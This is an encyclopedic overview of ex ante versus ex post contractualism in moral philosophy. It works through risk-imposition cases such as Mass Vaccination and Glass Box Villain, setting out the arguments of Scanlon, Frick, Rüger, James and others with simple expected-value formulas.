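# Ex ante contractualism and the permissibility of imposing risk

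## What does contractualism ask, and why is risk a problem for it?

Ex ante contractualism is a position in moral philosophy about when one person may expose others to danger. It grew out of the theory in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On that theory, people act rightly when they can justify what they do to each person it affects. This is easiest to apply when everyone knows in advance who will gain and who will lose, but people usually don't know this. Driving a car or licensing a drug carries a small chance of killing somebody, and contractualists disagree about what the person at risk may object to. Ex ante ("beforehand") contractualists measure her objection by the risk she runs, while ex post ("afterwards") contractualists measure it by the harm that the eventual victim suffers.

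### Complaints and reasonable rejection

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any "principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject" (quoted from his book in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, when he has in mind the reasons people have to accept or refuse a principle. The people he imagines know their own circumstances and want to be able to justify themselves to others who have their own, whereas the parties in John Rawls's theory of justice, the most influential modern social contract, choose principles without knowing who they will be.

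A complaint is one person's reason, on her own behalf, for objecting to an act or to the principle that allows it. Its strength depends on what she stands to lose, not on other people's losses or on whether the world as a whole would go worse. Loss here covers more than welfare. A rule that assigns burdens by race gives its victims a complaint that a lottery with the same burdens would not, because the racial rule fails to respect them as persons.

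Having a complaint against a principle is not enough to make rejecting it reasonable. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, sets out the Greater Burden Principle, according to which it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you when every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. To apply it, we find the strongest complaint that any one person has against each available principle, without adding different people's complaints together, and follow the principle for which that complaint is weakest.

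Since a principle governs everyone in a type of situation, Scanlon assesses it by "generic reasons", the reasons people in a given position commonly have, whatever their private tastes. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, repeats one of Scanlon's examples, in which a fortunate family cannot object to a duty to help others on the grounds that it will probably never need rescuing itself. Scanlon compares how much help matters to anyone who needs it with how burdensome it is for anyone who has to give it. He thus leaves out one kind of probability, the chance that this particular family will ever be in difficulty. Contractualists later disagreed about the separate question of whether he should also leave out the chance that a risky act will hurt a particular person.

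Scanlon accepts adding up harms within a single life because one person bears all of them. If many polluters each shorten a person's life by less than a minute, for example, the lost minutes can add up to a serious complaint. He objects to interpersonal aggregation, which adds up the benefits or harms of different people so that many small ones can outweigh one large one.

### Transmitter Room

The case he built against it concerns Jones, who lies trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Some heavy equipment has come down on his arm and crushed his hand, and it keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match is on, with a large audience and an hour still to run, and Jones's injury will get no worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once. (Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers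 and the World Cup*, posted the passage during that summer's tournament and remarked, half in jest, that as an appeal to common moral convictions it fails.)

For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, whether to help Jones immediately depends on how many people are watching. Losing fifteen minutes is a small harm, but with enough viewers these harms add up to more than an hour of Jones's agony, and on their view he must then wait. Contractualists compare Jones's loss with each viewer's individually, and no viewer loses anything comparable. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, traces the disagreement to the separateness of persons. A patient who endures an hour's pain for a year's health gets that year herself. The viewers' enjoyment does nothing for Jones, and there is no single being who has all of that enjoyment and for whom it would make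 his pain worthwhile.

Derek Parfit, a persistent critic of Scanlon, illustrated the contrast with an example. Blue faces a hundred days of pain, each of many other people faces ten, and we can treat either Blue or all the others. Utilitarians favour the others as soon as there are more than ten of them. One-by-one comparison favours Blue however many others there are, and Parfit thought most people would agree. He then changed the case so that everyone, including Blue, faces a hundred days, and we can spare either Blue all hundred or everyone ten. Blue still has the largest complaint, so the rule against adding up complaints favours treating Blue alone, a conclusion Parfit called clearly false. He thought that people favour Blue in the original case because Blue is so much worse off than the rest, and that the rule gives the right answer there only by coincidence.

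### Saving the greater number

Equal complaints are also a problem for contractualism. Five swimmers cling to one rock and a sixth to another while the tide rises, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same complaint against a principle that leaves her to drown. None of the five can strengthen hers by pointing out that four others will die beside her, because their deaths don't happen to her. Contractualism therefore seems to permit the lifeguard to toss a coin to decide which rock to reach.

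Scanlon's answer in 1998 was a tie-breaking argument. With one swimmer on each rock, the two complaints balance. If a second swimmer is added to one rock and the lifeguard decides exactly as before, the newcomer can object, on her own behalf, that her presence has made no difference, as though her life were not at stake. Nothing is left to balance her claim, so it breaks the tie in favour of the larger group. The philosopher Michael Otsuka replied that no single swimmer here has a sufficient complaint. The newcomer's claim alone is exactly as strong as the lone swimmer's, and it breaks the tie only when combined with the claim of the other swimmer on her rock.

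Scanlon now accepts this objection and thinks it was a mistake to bar interpersonal aggregation altogether. His revised view still allows only individuals to reject principles. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other, and W objects to a principle that lets the lifeguard save the three. If the principle is rejected, A, B and C die, but X, Y and Z are saved. The reasons X, Y and Z have for wanting to live offset those of A, B and C, which leaves nothing to weigh against W's own reason. The numbers matter because they affect the consequences of rejecting the principle, but the objection is still W's.

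This works only where the harms are the same size. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of when many small harms outweigh a large one. His present view of Transmitter Room is that a stranger's passing enjoyment is not relevant to whether we should relieve another person's agony, so there is nothing to add up. Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024) offers a different way for the number of people affected to matter without directly counting them.

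### Bob and the blameless driver

Everybody can foresee the outcomes in the cases of Jones and the swimmers. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that contractualist principles, unless they are aggregation under another name, are viable only in "a handful of oddball cases at the margins of social life". She argues that if these principles are extended to ordinary conduct that carries some risk, they rule out all action. A theory that applied only to harm that is certain would cover almost nothing, because even a man who points a gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger may do no harm. The gun may misfire, or he may have forgotten to load it (Fried's example, quoted in Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*).

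A person can impose a risk or fail to reduce one that already exists. A driver imposes a risk on the pedestrians she passes, while someone who owns a mine detector and stays in bed as labourers go out to till a mined field fails to reduce one. Contractualists apply the same test to both cases but weigh different burdens. A principle against imposing risks requires people to give up certain activities, whereas a principle requiring them to reduce risks demands effort or money, and sometimes the sacrifice of their own health. The complaint of the person at risk may also differ, because contractualists attach importance to whether a harm comes about through another person's agency. This gives them some ground for treating the driver more strictly than the owner of the detector. For failures to help, Scanlon holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when a slight or even moderate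 sacrifice would prevent it.

Driving is the standard example of the problem. Bob lives in a large city and gains a great deal from cars. He drives to work and to the shops, and he buys goods transported by road. While he is walking his dog, a car kills him, although the driver is sober, attentive and within the speed limit. Bob's early death outweighs everything he ever gained from cars, so he seems to have a complaint against any principle that permits driving. If driving were forbidden, each of the city's other residents could complain only of a less convenient life, which is a much smaller loss than Bob's. Contractualism does not allow these smaller losses to be added together, so Bob's complaint would be the strongest and driving would be wrong.

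The argument also applies to activities that don't involve cars. Suppose some useful activity gives each of a million people, independently, a one-in-100,000 chance of death. The probability that all of them survive is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or roughly 0.00005. Somebody will almost certainly die, and that person will have a complaint like Bob's. Scanlon replied in 1998 that principles need only demand a reasonable level of precaution. James doubts that this helps so long as complaints depend on what actually happens to people, because the burden of taking further care is then just another complaint, and a weak one compared with a premature death.

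Critics of utilitarianism often say that it demands too much, since it requires the affluent to go on giving until they have little left. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that contractualism is about as demanding in the current state of the world. She adds that a plausible utilitarianism would become much less demanding if the world improved, while contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world that people could practically bring about. Risk helps to explain why. Ending poverty would remove most of the claims on a utilitarian, but aircraft would still sometimes crash and kill people on the ground, and a contractualist who refuses to add up the benefits of flying has nothing to outweigh a victim's complaint.

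### Before or after

On the ex post answer, people's complaints depend on the harms they suffer in the outcomes an act may bring about. An ex post contractualist need not know who will die, only that someone will. She asks whether the principle is justifiable to that person, whose complaint she counts at full strength. If Bob's early death is a loss of 1,000 points on an invented scale and a lifetime of driving is a benefit of 10, Bob ends up 990 points worse off than he would have been without cars. A ban would leave each of his neighbours only 10 points worse off, so the ex post view requires banning cars.

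On the ex ante answer, a person's complaint depends on their prospect before the act, meaning their possible outcomes weighted by probability. The less likely a harm is, the less it counts. If Bob's lifetime chance of dying under a car is one in a thousand, his expected loss is 1 point, against a benefit of about 10. A ban on driving would therefore worsen his prospect and that of everyone else who faces the same odds, so none of them can reasonably reject the principle that permits driving. Bob's death is still a calamity for him, but it does not show that he could reasonably have rejected the principle.

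Both answers face a problem, and James presents the choice between them as a dilemma. Ex post contractualists struggle to justify the risks created by most public policy and much of ordinary life. Scanlon's second thoughts about aggregation do not obviously help them. If a viewer's enjoyment is irrelevant beside Jones's pain, a shopper's saved half hour looks just as irrelevant beside Bob's death, however many shoppers there are. Ex ante contractualists can allow driving, but where everyone faces the same odds, the principle with the best prospect for each person also has the greatest expected total. It is then unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's expected gains and losses across everybody.

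Scanlon has held both views. In 1998 he chose the ex post view, because some rules improve everyone's prospects in advance and are still intolerable, such as a lottery that forces a few unwilling people into painful and dangerous medical experiments. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he began by defending his account of responsibility against an example by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, then argued that the example exposed a problem with how contractualists take risk into account. He adopted the ex ante view and, according to Rüger, credited an early version of a paper by Johann Frick. Frick's defence of the view starts from what we would choose for one person if hers were the only interests at stake. Rüger and Otsuka are among those who did not adopt it.

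## How does the ex ante test decide which risks may be imposed?

To apply the ex ante test, we list the decision-maker's options, including doing nothing, and work out each person's prospect under each one. A person's complaint against an option is the amount by which her prospect under it falls short of her best prospect under any option. We then find the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

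In symbols, let i stand for a person, a for an option, and s for one of the ways things might turn out. The value of i's prospect under a is

V(i, a) = Σ p(s) × u(i, a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability that things turn out in way s, u(i, a, s) is how well i's life goes if we choose a and s happens, and Σ means that we add up these products for every s. Her complaint against a is

C(i, a) = (the highest V(i, b) among all the options b) − V(i, a)

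which is zero if no option is better for her than a. For each option we then take the largest C(i, a) that anyone has, and the test selects the option for which this figure is smallest.

The ex ante contractualist adds only within each person's prospect, then compares one person's complaint with another's. A utilitarian would also add V(i, a) across everyone and choose the option with the highest total. On the figures used earlier, Bob, the pedestrian killed by a careful driver, was 9 points better off in prospect with cars than without them, so he had a complaint of 9 against banning cars and none against allowing them.

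The formula simplifies the theory in two ways. First, Scanlonian contractualists assess principles rather than single acts, so a person's prospect should strictly include everything that the general adoption of a principle would do to her. In Suikkanen's version of the test, we multiply each burden a principle might bring someone by its likelihood and add up the results. She can reasonably reject the principle if her total is high and some alternative would give nobody a total as high. Second, the formula measures only well-being. Contractualists have to consider complaints about unfair or disrespectful treatment separately, and they have no formula for weighing them.

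### Mass Vaccination

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, compares the ex ante and ex post answers in a case he calls Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill a million young children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying because the vaccine does nothing. Each child's outcome is independent of the others'. Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for the other 1,000, who have a known genetic peculiarity. We know who these 1,000 are before we choose, and Frick calls them the doomed children. He calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 the luckless children.

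Rüger values life in full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99 to every child. The table applies the same formula to all three vaccines and uses "doomed" throughout for the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would fail.

| | Prospect of an ordinary child | Prospect of a doomed child | Strongest ex ante complaint | Expected total for all children |
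|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8,000,000 |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 9,990,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 10 | 0 | 9.99 | 9,990,000 |

An ordinary child can object to Vaccine 1 because she would have been 2 points better off with Vaccine 3. She can object to Vaccine 2 for the same reason, but the difference is only 0.01 points. A doomed child can object to Vaccine 3 because it gives her nothing, when another vaccine would have given her a prospect worth 9.99 points. The test therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last.

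The order stays the same if we compare the vaccines two at a time. When only Vaccines 1 and 2 are available, every child has a complaint of 1.99 against Vaccine 1 and none against Vaccine 2. When only Vaccines 1 and 3 are available, the ordinary children have a complaint of 2 against Vaccine 1 and the doomed have one of 8 against Vaccine 3. The doomed children's complaint is easily the strongest, although Rüger thinks Frick overlooks that it is weaker than a complaint against losing a healthy life, since their alternative is life with a paralysed leg.

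Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected number of deaths, 1,000, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to the other, and would choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1. The ex ante test ranks Vaccine 3 last because all the deaths it causes would be among children who never had a chance of benefiting from it.

Ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1. The probability that all million children survive under Vaccine 2 is 0.999^1,000,000, which has more than four hundred zeros after the decimal point, so at least one child will almost certainly die. She would have lived with Vaccine 1, so she is 8 points worse off. Nobody loses more than 2 points by getting Vaccine 1. Rüger expects an ex post contractualist to be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3.

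Frick thinks this indifference is a mistake. With Vaccine 2 "we know that someone will die", whereas with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die", and he holds that we abandon somebody only with Vaccine 3. Suikkanen agrees that Vaccine 2 is intuitively the right choice and compares it with ordinary immunisation. People accept vaccines against serious but non-fatal diseases even when they know that a few children will die from side effects.

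### The argument from the single-person case

Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 begins with a case in which Ann is the only infected child and her guardian, who cares only about Ann's interests, must choose between Vaccines 1 and 2.

1. Ann's guardian ought to choose Vaccine 2, because it is worth 9.99 to Ann and Vaccine 1 is worth 8.
2. Having done so, the guardian can justify the choice to Ann however it turns out, since it was in her best interests when they had to choose.
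3. When a million children are infected, Vaccines 1 and 2 offer each of them exactly the outcomes and odds that they offered Ann.
4. What a child can object to depends on what the choice does to her, so the presence of the other children gives her no new complaint.
5. Vaccine 2 is therefore justifiable to every child. Vaccine 1 is not, because we could not tell any child that we had done what was best for her.

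The conclusion that Vaccine 2 is better for Ann hardly depends on Rüger's figures. It holds as long as life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99, which means the disability need only reduce the value of a healthy life by more than a thousandth. But the figures matter a great deal to how much risk the test allows. If a paralysed leg takes 2 points off a life worth 10, Ann's guardian should accept any risk of death below one in five to avoid it. A vaccine with a 19 per cent failure rate would be worth 8.1 to each child, and the test would favour it over Vaccine 1 although about 190,000 children would die. People who find this appalling may conclude that a paralysed leg takes much less than 2 points off a child's life. At half a point, the guardian should accept only risks below one in twenty. They may also conclude that a guardian should not go by expected value when a child's life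 is at stake.

*Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) develops an objection of this sort. People differ in how much risk they will accept for a better expected result, and cautious people could reasonably reject the limits on risk that the ex ante approach would set. The paper defends a version of contractualism adjusted for risk preferences, using an average across the population. In Mass Vaccination the adjustment would have to be very large to matter. If we model caution as treating the 99.9 per cent chance of the good outcome as if it were smaller, Ann's guardian would have to treat it as less than 80 per cent before preferring Vaccine 1. If the failure rate were 19 per cent, a little caution would be enough to reverse the choice. Some guardians would then want Vaccine 1 and others Vaccine 2, and no vaccine would be best for every child by her own guardian's standards. A contractualist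 could reply that generic reasons leave out private tastes, but it is not obvious that caution about a child's death is a mere taste.

Ex post contractualists mostly attack the claim that the other children make no difference. They hold that a luckless child's complaint has its full force because it was certain from the start that some child would die. Frick replies with the case of a child, Clara, who chooses Vaccine 2 for herself, alone, and dies. Clara has no complaint. According to Frick, ex post contractualists must then hold that a child in the crowd who took the same risk and died does have a complaint, because somebody else would have died if she had not. This makes her complaint depend on what happens to other people in other possible outcomes, which Frick regards as a disguised form of interpersonal aggregation. Rüger calls the argument from the single-person case very seductive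 but rejects it because of what he thinks it would commit contractualists to in a case about hostages in glass boxes.

### When one option is best for everyone

If the argument is sound, it applies well beyond vaccines. It supports the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that we ought to choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected benefit than any alternative does. The principle follows from the formula. If option a meets this condition, each person's complaint against it, C(i, a), is zero, and everyone has a complaint greater than zero against every other option. The strongest complaint against a is therefore weaker than the strongest complaint against any alternative.

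Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, explains the appeal of the principle in terms of presumed consent. Anyone who violates it acts on behalf of the people affected but does something they would all rationally want her not to do. He quotes the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, who warn that a planner guided by final outcomes may "stand alone against the unanimous wishes of her constituency". He considers this a very implausible implication for ex post contractualists to accept, but some egalitarians must accept it too, because they care about how equal people's lives turn out to be. They may prefer Vaccine 1, which leaves all the children equally well off, to Vaccine 2, which leaves most of them healthy and about a thousand dead, even though every child's prospects are worse under Vaccine 1.

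The principle requires only that everyone would choose the same option, not that everyone runs the same risk. Someone who lives on a busy road is more likely to be killed by a car than someone who lives on a quiet one, but driving may still be in the interests of both.

### Competitive cases

People's interests often conflict before anyone knows the outcome. Frick calls such cases competitive ex ante. The choice between Vaccines 2 and 3 is one, because an ordinary child is slightly better off with Vaccine 3 and a doomed child is far worse off with it. The ex ante Pareto principle does not apply, since neither vaccine is best for everyone. The argument from the single-person case does not settle the choice either, because each child's guardian would choose what was best for that child, and the guardians would disagree.

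*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* concerns routine, socially beneficial activities whose risks fall unequally. Unlike the choice between Vaccines 1 and 2, these cases cannot be broken down into identical gambles. This limits what Frick's argument can establish about ordinary life, because most of the risks that people impose on each other leave some of them with worse prospects than they would otherwise have had.

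The test still gives an answer in competitive cases, because the formula needs only the strongest complaint against each option. But we cannot justify Vaccine 2 to an ordinary child by saying that it was best for her, since she would have been a little safer with Vaccine 3. We can tell her that her expected loss was tiny compared with what a doomed child would have lost. This is how Scanlon originally compared burdens, except that the burdens are now expected ones. To support using expected burdens, Frick also argues, from a case about a single trapped miner, that a person who faces certain death has a stronger claim than one who faces a small chance of it.

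The test's results can be hard to accept. In a case by the philosopher Joe Horton, which Rüger discusses, a villain holds one captive alone and ten billion others elsewhere. We must choose whether he cuts off the lone captive's hand or kills ten of the others at random. Each of the ten billion has a one-in-a-billion chance of death. If a hand is worth 1 point and a life 10, the lone captive's complaint is a hundred million times as strong as anyone else's, so the test favours letting the villain kill ten people. This result follows from the same ban on adding up complaints that saved a thousand children from abandonment in the choice between Vaccines 1 and 3. Frick avoids the conclusion that we should let the ten die by accepting that contractualism is only part of morality and that other principles can override it.

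Whether a case is competitive can also depend on what people know. Rüger imagines that we must choose between two hazards. The first exposes each of a million people to a near-certain loss of a leg, and the second exposes each member of a different group, of 10,000, to a 10 per cent risk of death. He assumes that a 10 per cent risk of death grounds the stronger complaint, so the test favours the first hazard. Now suppose that nobody knows who belongs to which group. Everyone then has a 99 per cent chance of losing a leg under the first hazard and roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of dying under the second. The test now favours the second, because it gives everyone better prospects. If a list then reveals who is in each group, the test favours the first again. Rüger finds it implausible that a list could matter so much when the same hazards threaten the same people.

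### What the probabilities measure

The trouble with the lists comes from p(s) in the formula, which could be an epistemic or an objective probability. Epistemic probability is how confident our evidence entitles us to be, whereas objective probability is the event's actual chance of happening, whatever our evidence. A card lying face down has a one-in-four epistemic probability of being a heart, but its objective probability is already one or zero. Frick uses epistemic probabilities and thinks the distinction makes no difference to whether a risk is permissible. He considers a variant in which an expensive test could show which children a vaccine would fail. He thinks we may give the vaccine without the test if testing costs more than anyone could reasonably expect us to pay. We can then tell each child that, given the evidence we could reasonably be expected to gather, the vaccine was very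 likely to help her.

Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante view that gives priority to objective probabilities. When we are uncertain only because we can't tell who the victim is, he thinks we should describe the people at risk in a way that reveals the chances they actually face. Hiding the lists then makes no difference, because the members of the smaller group still run a 10 per cent risk of death. But his view makes Vaccine 2 harder to assess, because the earlier ranking stands only if the vaccine fails at random. If it fails because of an undetected gene that some children already carry, those children are certain to die under it, and their complaint against it counts in full. Vaccine 1 would then be the right choice, even though no doctor could tell the two situations apart. Rüger raises a more basic doubt about whether objective chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is less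 attractive if it depends on them.

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, the ex ante test may favor an option that it would rank lower once the outcome is known. Once we have given Vaccine 2 and know which children died, those children are in the same position as the doomed children, and the test ranks Vaccine 1 above abandoning the doomed. We could have predicted this before choosing, because it holds for practically every way in which Vaccine 2 might turn out. Rüger argues against choosing in this way by defending Weak Stochastic Dominance, the principle that if we ought to prefer every possible result of one option to every possible result of another, we ought to choose the first. Following the test in Horton's case violates this principle outright. Choosing Vaccine 2 does not strictly violate it, because there is a minute chance that no child dies.

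According to Rüger, Frick replies that our ignorance was a morally relevant feature of the choice. If Vaccine 2 was right at the time, learning the victims' names gives us no reason to regret it. Rüger accepts that uncertainty can matter, but not when we can foresee that we will wish we had chosen otherwise whatever happens. Ann's guardian cannot foresee this, because although she will wish she had chosen Vaccine 1 if Ann dies, there was a 99.9 per cent chance that she would be glad she hadn't. The same is true of each child's guardian when many children are vaccinated, but whoever chose for all of them is almost certain to look back on a death that Vaccine 1 would have prevented. Much of the disagreement between Frick and Rüger is about which of these perspectives matters.

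### James's route to the ex ante view

James reaches the ex ante view without relying on gambles that involve only one person. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* he connects it with the purpose of moral principles, which is to let people govern their own conduct, something they can do only with the information available to them. An ex post contractualist can let agents decide on the evidence, but she holds that the actual facts determine whether they acted rightly. James thinks the ex ante contractualist must deny this, and must also deny moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how well or badly someone acted. On this view, two drivers who take the same care on the same road act equally well even if one of them kills a pedestrian.

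Because principles depend on what agents can know, they may differ from one agent to another. The chance that I will kill somebody on a drive to the shop may be too small for me to take into account. But a traffic authority deals with thousands of such trips, so the same risk may give it a good reason to change the speed limit. James worries that the burden of taking further care is too weak a complaint to set against a death. The ex ante view also answers this worry, because it compares that burden with a small risk of death, against which the burden carries more weight.

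James does not always reach the verdicts that the formula gives. Suppose a hundred labourers are about to till a field, and one of them is certain to set off its only mine. You own the mine detector, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out and use it. The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, who devised the case, stipulates that the explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Under the formula, each labourer's complaint is a hundredth of 10, or 0.1, against your 1, so you need not go. James regards it as an easy rescue, because each labourer faces a substantial chance of death and you face only an illness. He does not reduce a labourer's claim to help in proportion to that labourer's chance of being the victim. On this point he sides with Moreau, an ex post contractualist, against the formula, but he still judges the case by what you could know when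 you decided.

James accepts that his approach requires someone to judge when a chance is substantial enough to count in full, which the formula would have settled by arithmetic. He argues that contractualist principles can still guide policy by setting the terms within which officials choose. He also thinks it largely an illusion that cost-benefit analysis could do without moral judgement, because any decision rule needs a moral justification and without one is no better grounded than a coin toss.

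## Does the ex ante test let the numbers count after all?

The ex ante test never adds one person's complaint to another's. But the number of people affected can still change its result, because someone's chance of being the victim often depends on how many others are in the same position. Rüger devised a case in which a hostage dies as a result of this.

### Glass Box Villain

A villain has locked 26 hostages, from Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes, and he makes you choose where he will shoot. Zeta's box has ordinary glass and the other 25 have extra-heavy glass. If he fires at Zeta's box, the bullet will kill her and the others will be unharmed. If he fires at the other 25, the heavy glass will divert the bullets, but debris will permanently disfigure the hostages inside. If you refuse to choose, he will blow up all 26. Rüger values a life in full health at 10, a life with the disfigurement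 at 9.5 and death at 0.

While you can see into the boxes, ex ante and ex post contractualists agree. Zeta has a complaint of 10 against a shot at her box and each of the others has a complaint of 0.5 against a shot at theirs, so you should let the villain disfigure the 25. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is behind the ordinary glass. As far as anyone can tell, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being there. Her prospects are:

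- if he fires at the ordinary box, 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62
- if he fires at the 25 heavy boxes, 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

The killing gives every hostage a better prospect, so nobody has an ex ante complaint against it and the test requires you to choose it. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter, since you never had a reason to favour Zeta as a person over the other hostages.

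The verdict depends on how many hostages there are. Suppose there are n, with one in the ordinary box. The killing gives each of them a prospect of 10 − 10/n, and the alternative gives each of them 10 − 0.5(n − 1)/n. The killing is better for everyone when 0.5(n − 1) is greater than 10, or n is greater than 21. With 20 hostages the test forbids the killing, with 21 the two prospects are equal, and with 22 the test requires the killing, although no hostage's possible injuries have changed. A milder injury raises the threshold. If the debris caused a headache worth a thousandth of a point, the test would require the killing once there were more than 10,000 other hostages.

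A utilitarian would use the same inequality, because each hostage's prospect is the group's total divided by n. Fried noted this convergence before Frick published his theory. If risks fall evenly and people's attitudes to them vary in the ordinary way, then by choosing from the ex ante standpoint "we end up with an aggregative solution by a different route". She thinks this is typical of bodily harm, because we seldom know how one person's risk differs from another's, or cannot act on that knowledge systematically if we have it.

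Frick calls this feature of his view "counting the numbers without aggregating". Each hostage weighs her own chance of death against her own chance of disfigurement, just as Ann's guardian weighed the two vaccines, and nobody adds up the injuries of different people. All 26 hostages would ask for the single shot if consulted. Rüger replies that a contractualist should find this result worrying, since a hostage's disfigurement does not become worse for her when 24 others are disfigured too. He concedes that this objection partly assumes its conclusion, since someone who starts from each person's prospects will accept the result.

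A defender can add that drivers and their passengers already make this kind of trade, accepting a few deaths for the convenience of a great many people. But when someone sets out in a car, it is usually still open who, if anyone, will die, whereas the person behind the ordinary glass is already there. Frick also cannot deal with this case as he dealt with Horton's, by letting other moral principles override contractualism. Adding up the harms favours the same choice as the test here, because 25 disfigurements come to 12.5 points and the death to only 10. He would need a different kind of principle, such as a rule against sacrificing people.

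### Victims nobody can name

Rüger also alters Mass Vaccination, the choice among three vaccines for a million children. Vaccine 3* fails exactly 1,000 children who share a genetic peculiarity. We have tested every child, but the computer broke down before anyone saw the names of those 1,000. Every child's prospect under Vaccine 3* is 9.99, the same as under Vaccine 2, so on the ex ante test those two are tied and both rank above Vaccine 1, while Vaccine 3 still ranks last. Rüger objects that Vaccines 3 and 3* are alike in every way that matters, since in both cases we know that exactly 1,000 children whom the vaccine was never going to help will die.

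To support this, he introduces Vaccine 3**, which fails a different and equally unknown group of 1,000. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick 3* at random. Then the computer recovers the list for 3*. Rüger thinks we clearly should not switch to 3**, because this would be a needless second lottery that arbitrarily favoured one group over another. But the test requires the switch, because a child on the list has a prospect of 0 under 3* and 9.99 under 3**, while every other child loses only 0.01 by the change. If the computer then recovered the list for 3** too, and a third such vaccine were available, we would have to switch again. A defender can accept this, on the grounds that switching has no drawback and gives the children on the list a real hope of surviving, but it takes that hope away from 1,000 others whose names we don't yet know.

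The case suggests that a decision-maker could make a risk permissible by not finding out who the victim is. Frick answers that we must gather whatever information others can reasonably expect us to gather. But the ex ante test itself does not seem to support this duty. Suppose you could look into the ordinary box with no effort. If you looked and then followed the test, you would save whoever was inside, so each hostage's prospect before you looked would be 9.52. If you did not look, it would be 9.62. The hostages therefore all have a complaint against your looking and no complaint against your staying ignorant. Frick could defend the duty as a general principle, since people mostly do better when those who decide for them find out what they can, but the hostages would then have to accept a rule that worsens their prospects in this case.

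Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger that ex ante contractualists could avoid the problem by denying that each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being behind the ordinary glass, because somebody is already there and the killing is not in that person's interest. Rüger answers that Frick cannot say this, because it is equally settled which children Vaccine 3* will fail, and Frick's view permits that vaccine. Steuwer can, since he gives priority to objective probabilities. But if a truly random draw put someone behind the ordinary glass only after you had chosen, he too would have to let the villain shoot.

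Steuwer thinks that relying on names can mislead us about whether people's interests conflict. A doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. She knows that one has disease x and the other disease y, but not which has which. If she thinks of them as Deborah and Eric, their prospects are identical and their interests seem to coincide. But she already knows that any treatment will favour one over the other, and she can see this when she thinks of them as the patient with x and the patient with y.

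Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that the principle is not fully defined for this sort of reason, and considers two ways to complete it. On the subvaluationist reading, an option need only be better for everyone under some way of picking people out. This makes the principle equivalent to a version of utilitarianism, because we could always hand out numbered tickets at random and describe people as the holder of ticket 1, the holder of ticket 2 and so on. Everyone so described would have the same average prospect. Mahtani prefers the supervaluationist reading, on which an option must be better for everyone however we pick them out. The killing in Glass Box Villain fails this condition because it is worse for "the person behind the ordinary glass". A contractualist who adopts this reading must still limit which descriptions count, because Vaccine 2 also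 fails if "the child who will die" is allowed.

### Deciding as if you knew

The boxes also illustrate Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument against the ex ante Pareto principle in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012). You don't know who is behind the ordinary glass, but you can go through the possibilities.

1. If it is Ann, and you knew this, you ought to save her. The same is true of Bob, Carl and each of the others.
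2. You therefore already know what you ought to do if you had full information, whatever that information turned out to be.
3. If you know that one option would be the right choice on full information, whatever the facts are, it is irrational to choose another.
4. You ought to save the person behind the ordinary glass.

The third step is their Principle of Full Information. In their own example, two children, Adam and Bill, are going blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give both of them one of two medicines. The safe medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The risky medicine fully preserves one child's sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with even odds as to which. The risky medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve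 assume that if Teresa knew which child would do badly, she ought to choose the safe medicine, because the worse off have a special claim. This assumption is egalitarian. A contractualist who compares only the size of losses would not share it, since the risky medicine gives the lucky child 0.2 more than the safe one and the unlucky child 0.15 less. In the glass boxes case, contractualists and egalitarians agree about what to do when the victim is known, so the argument doesn't need the assumption.

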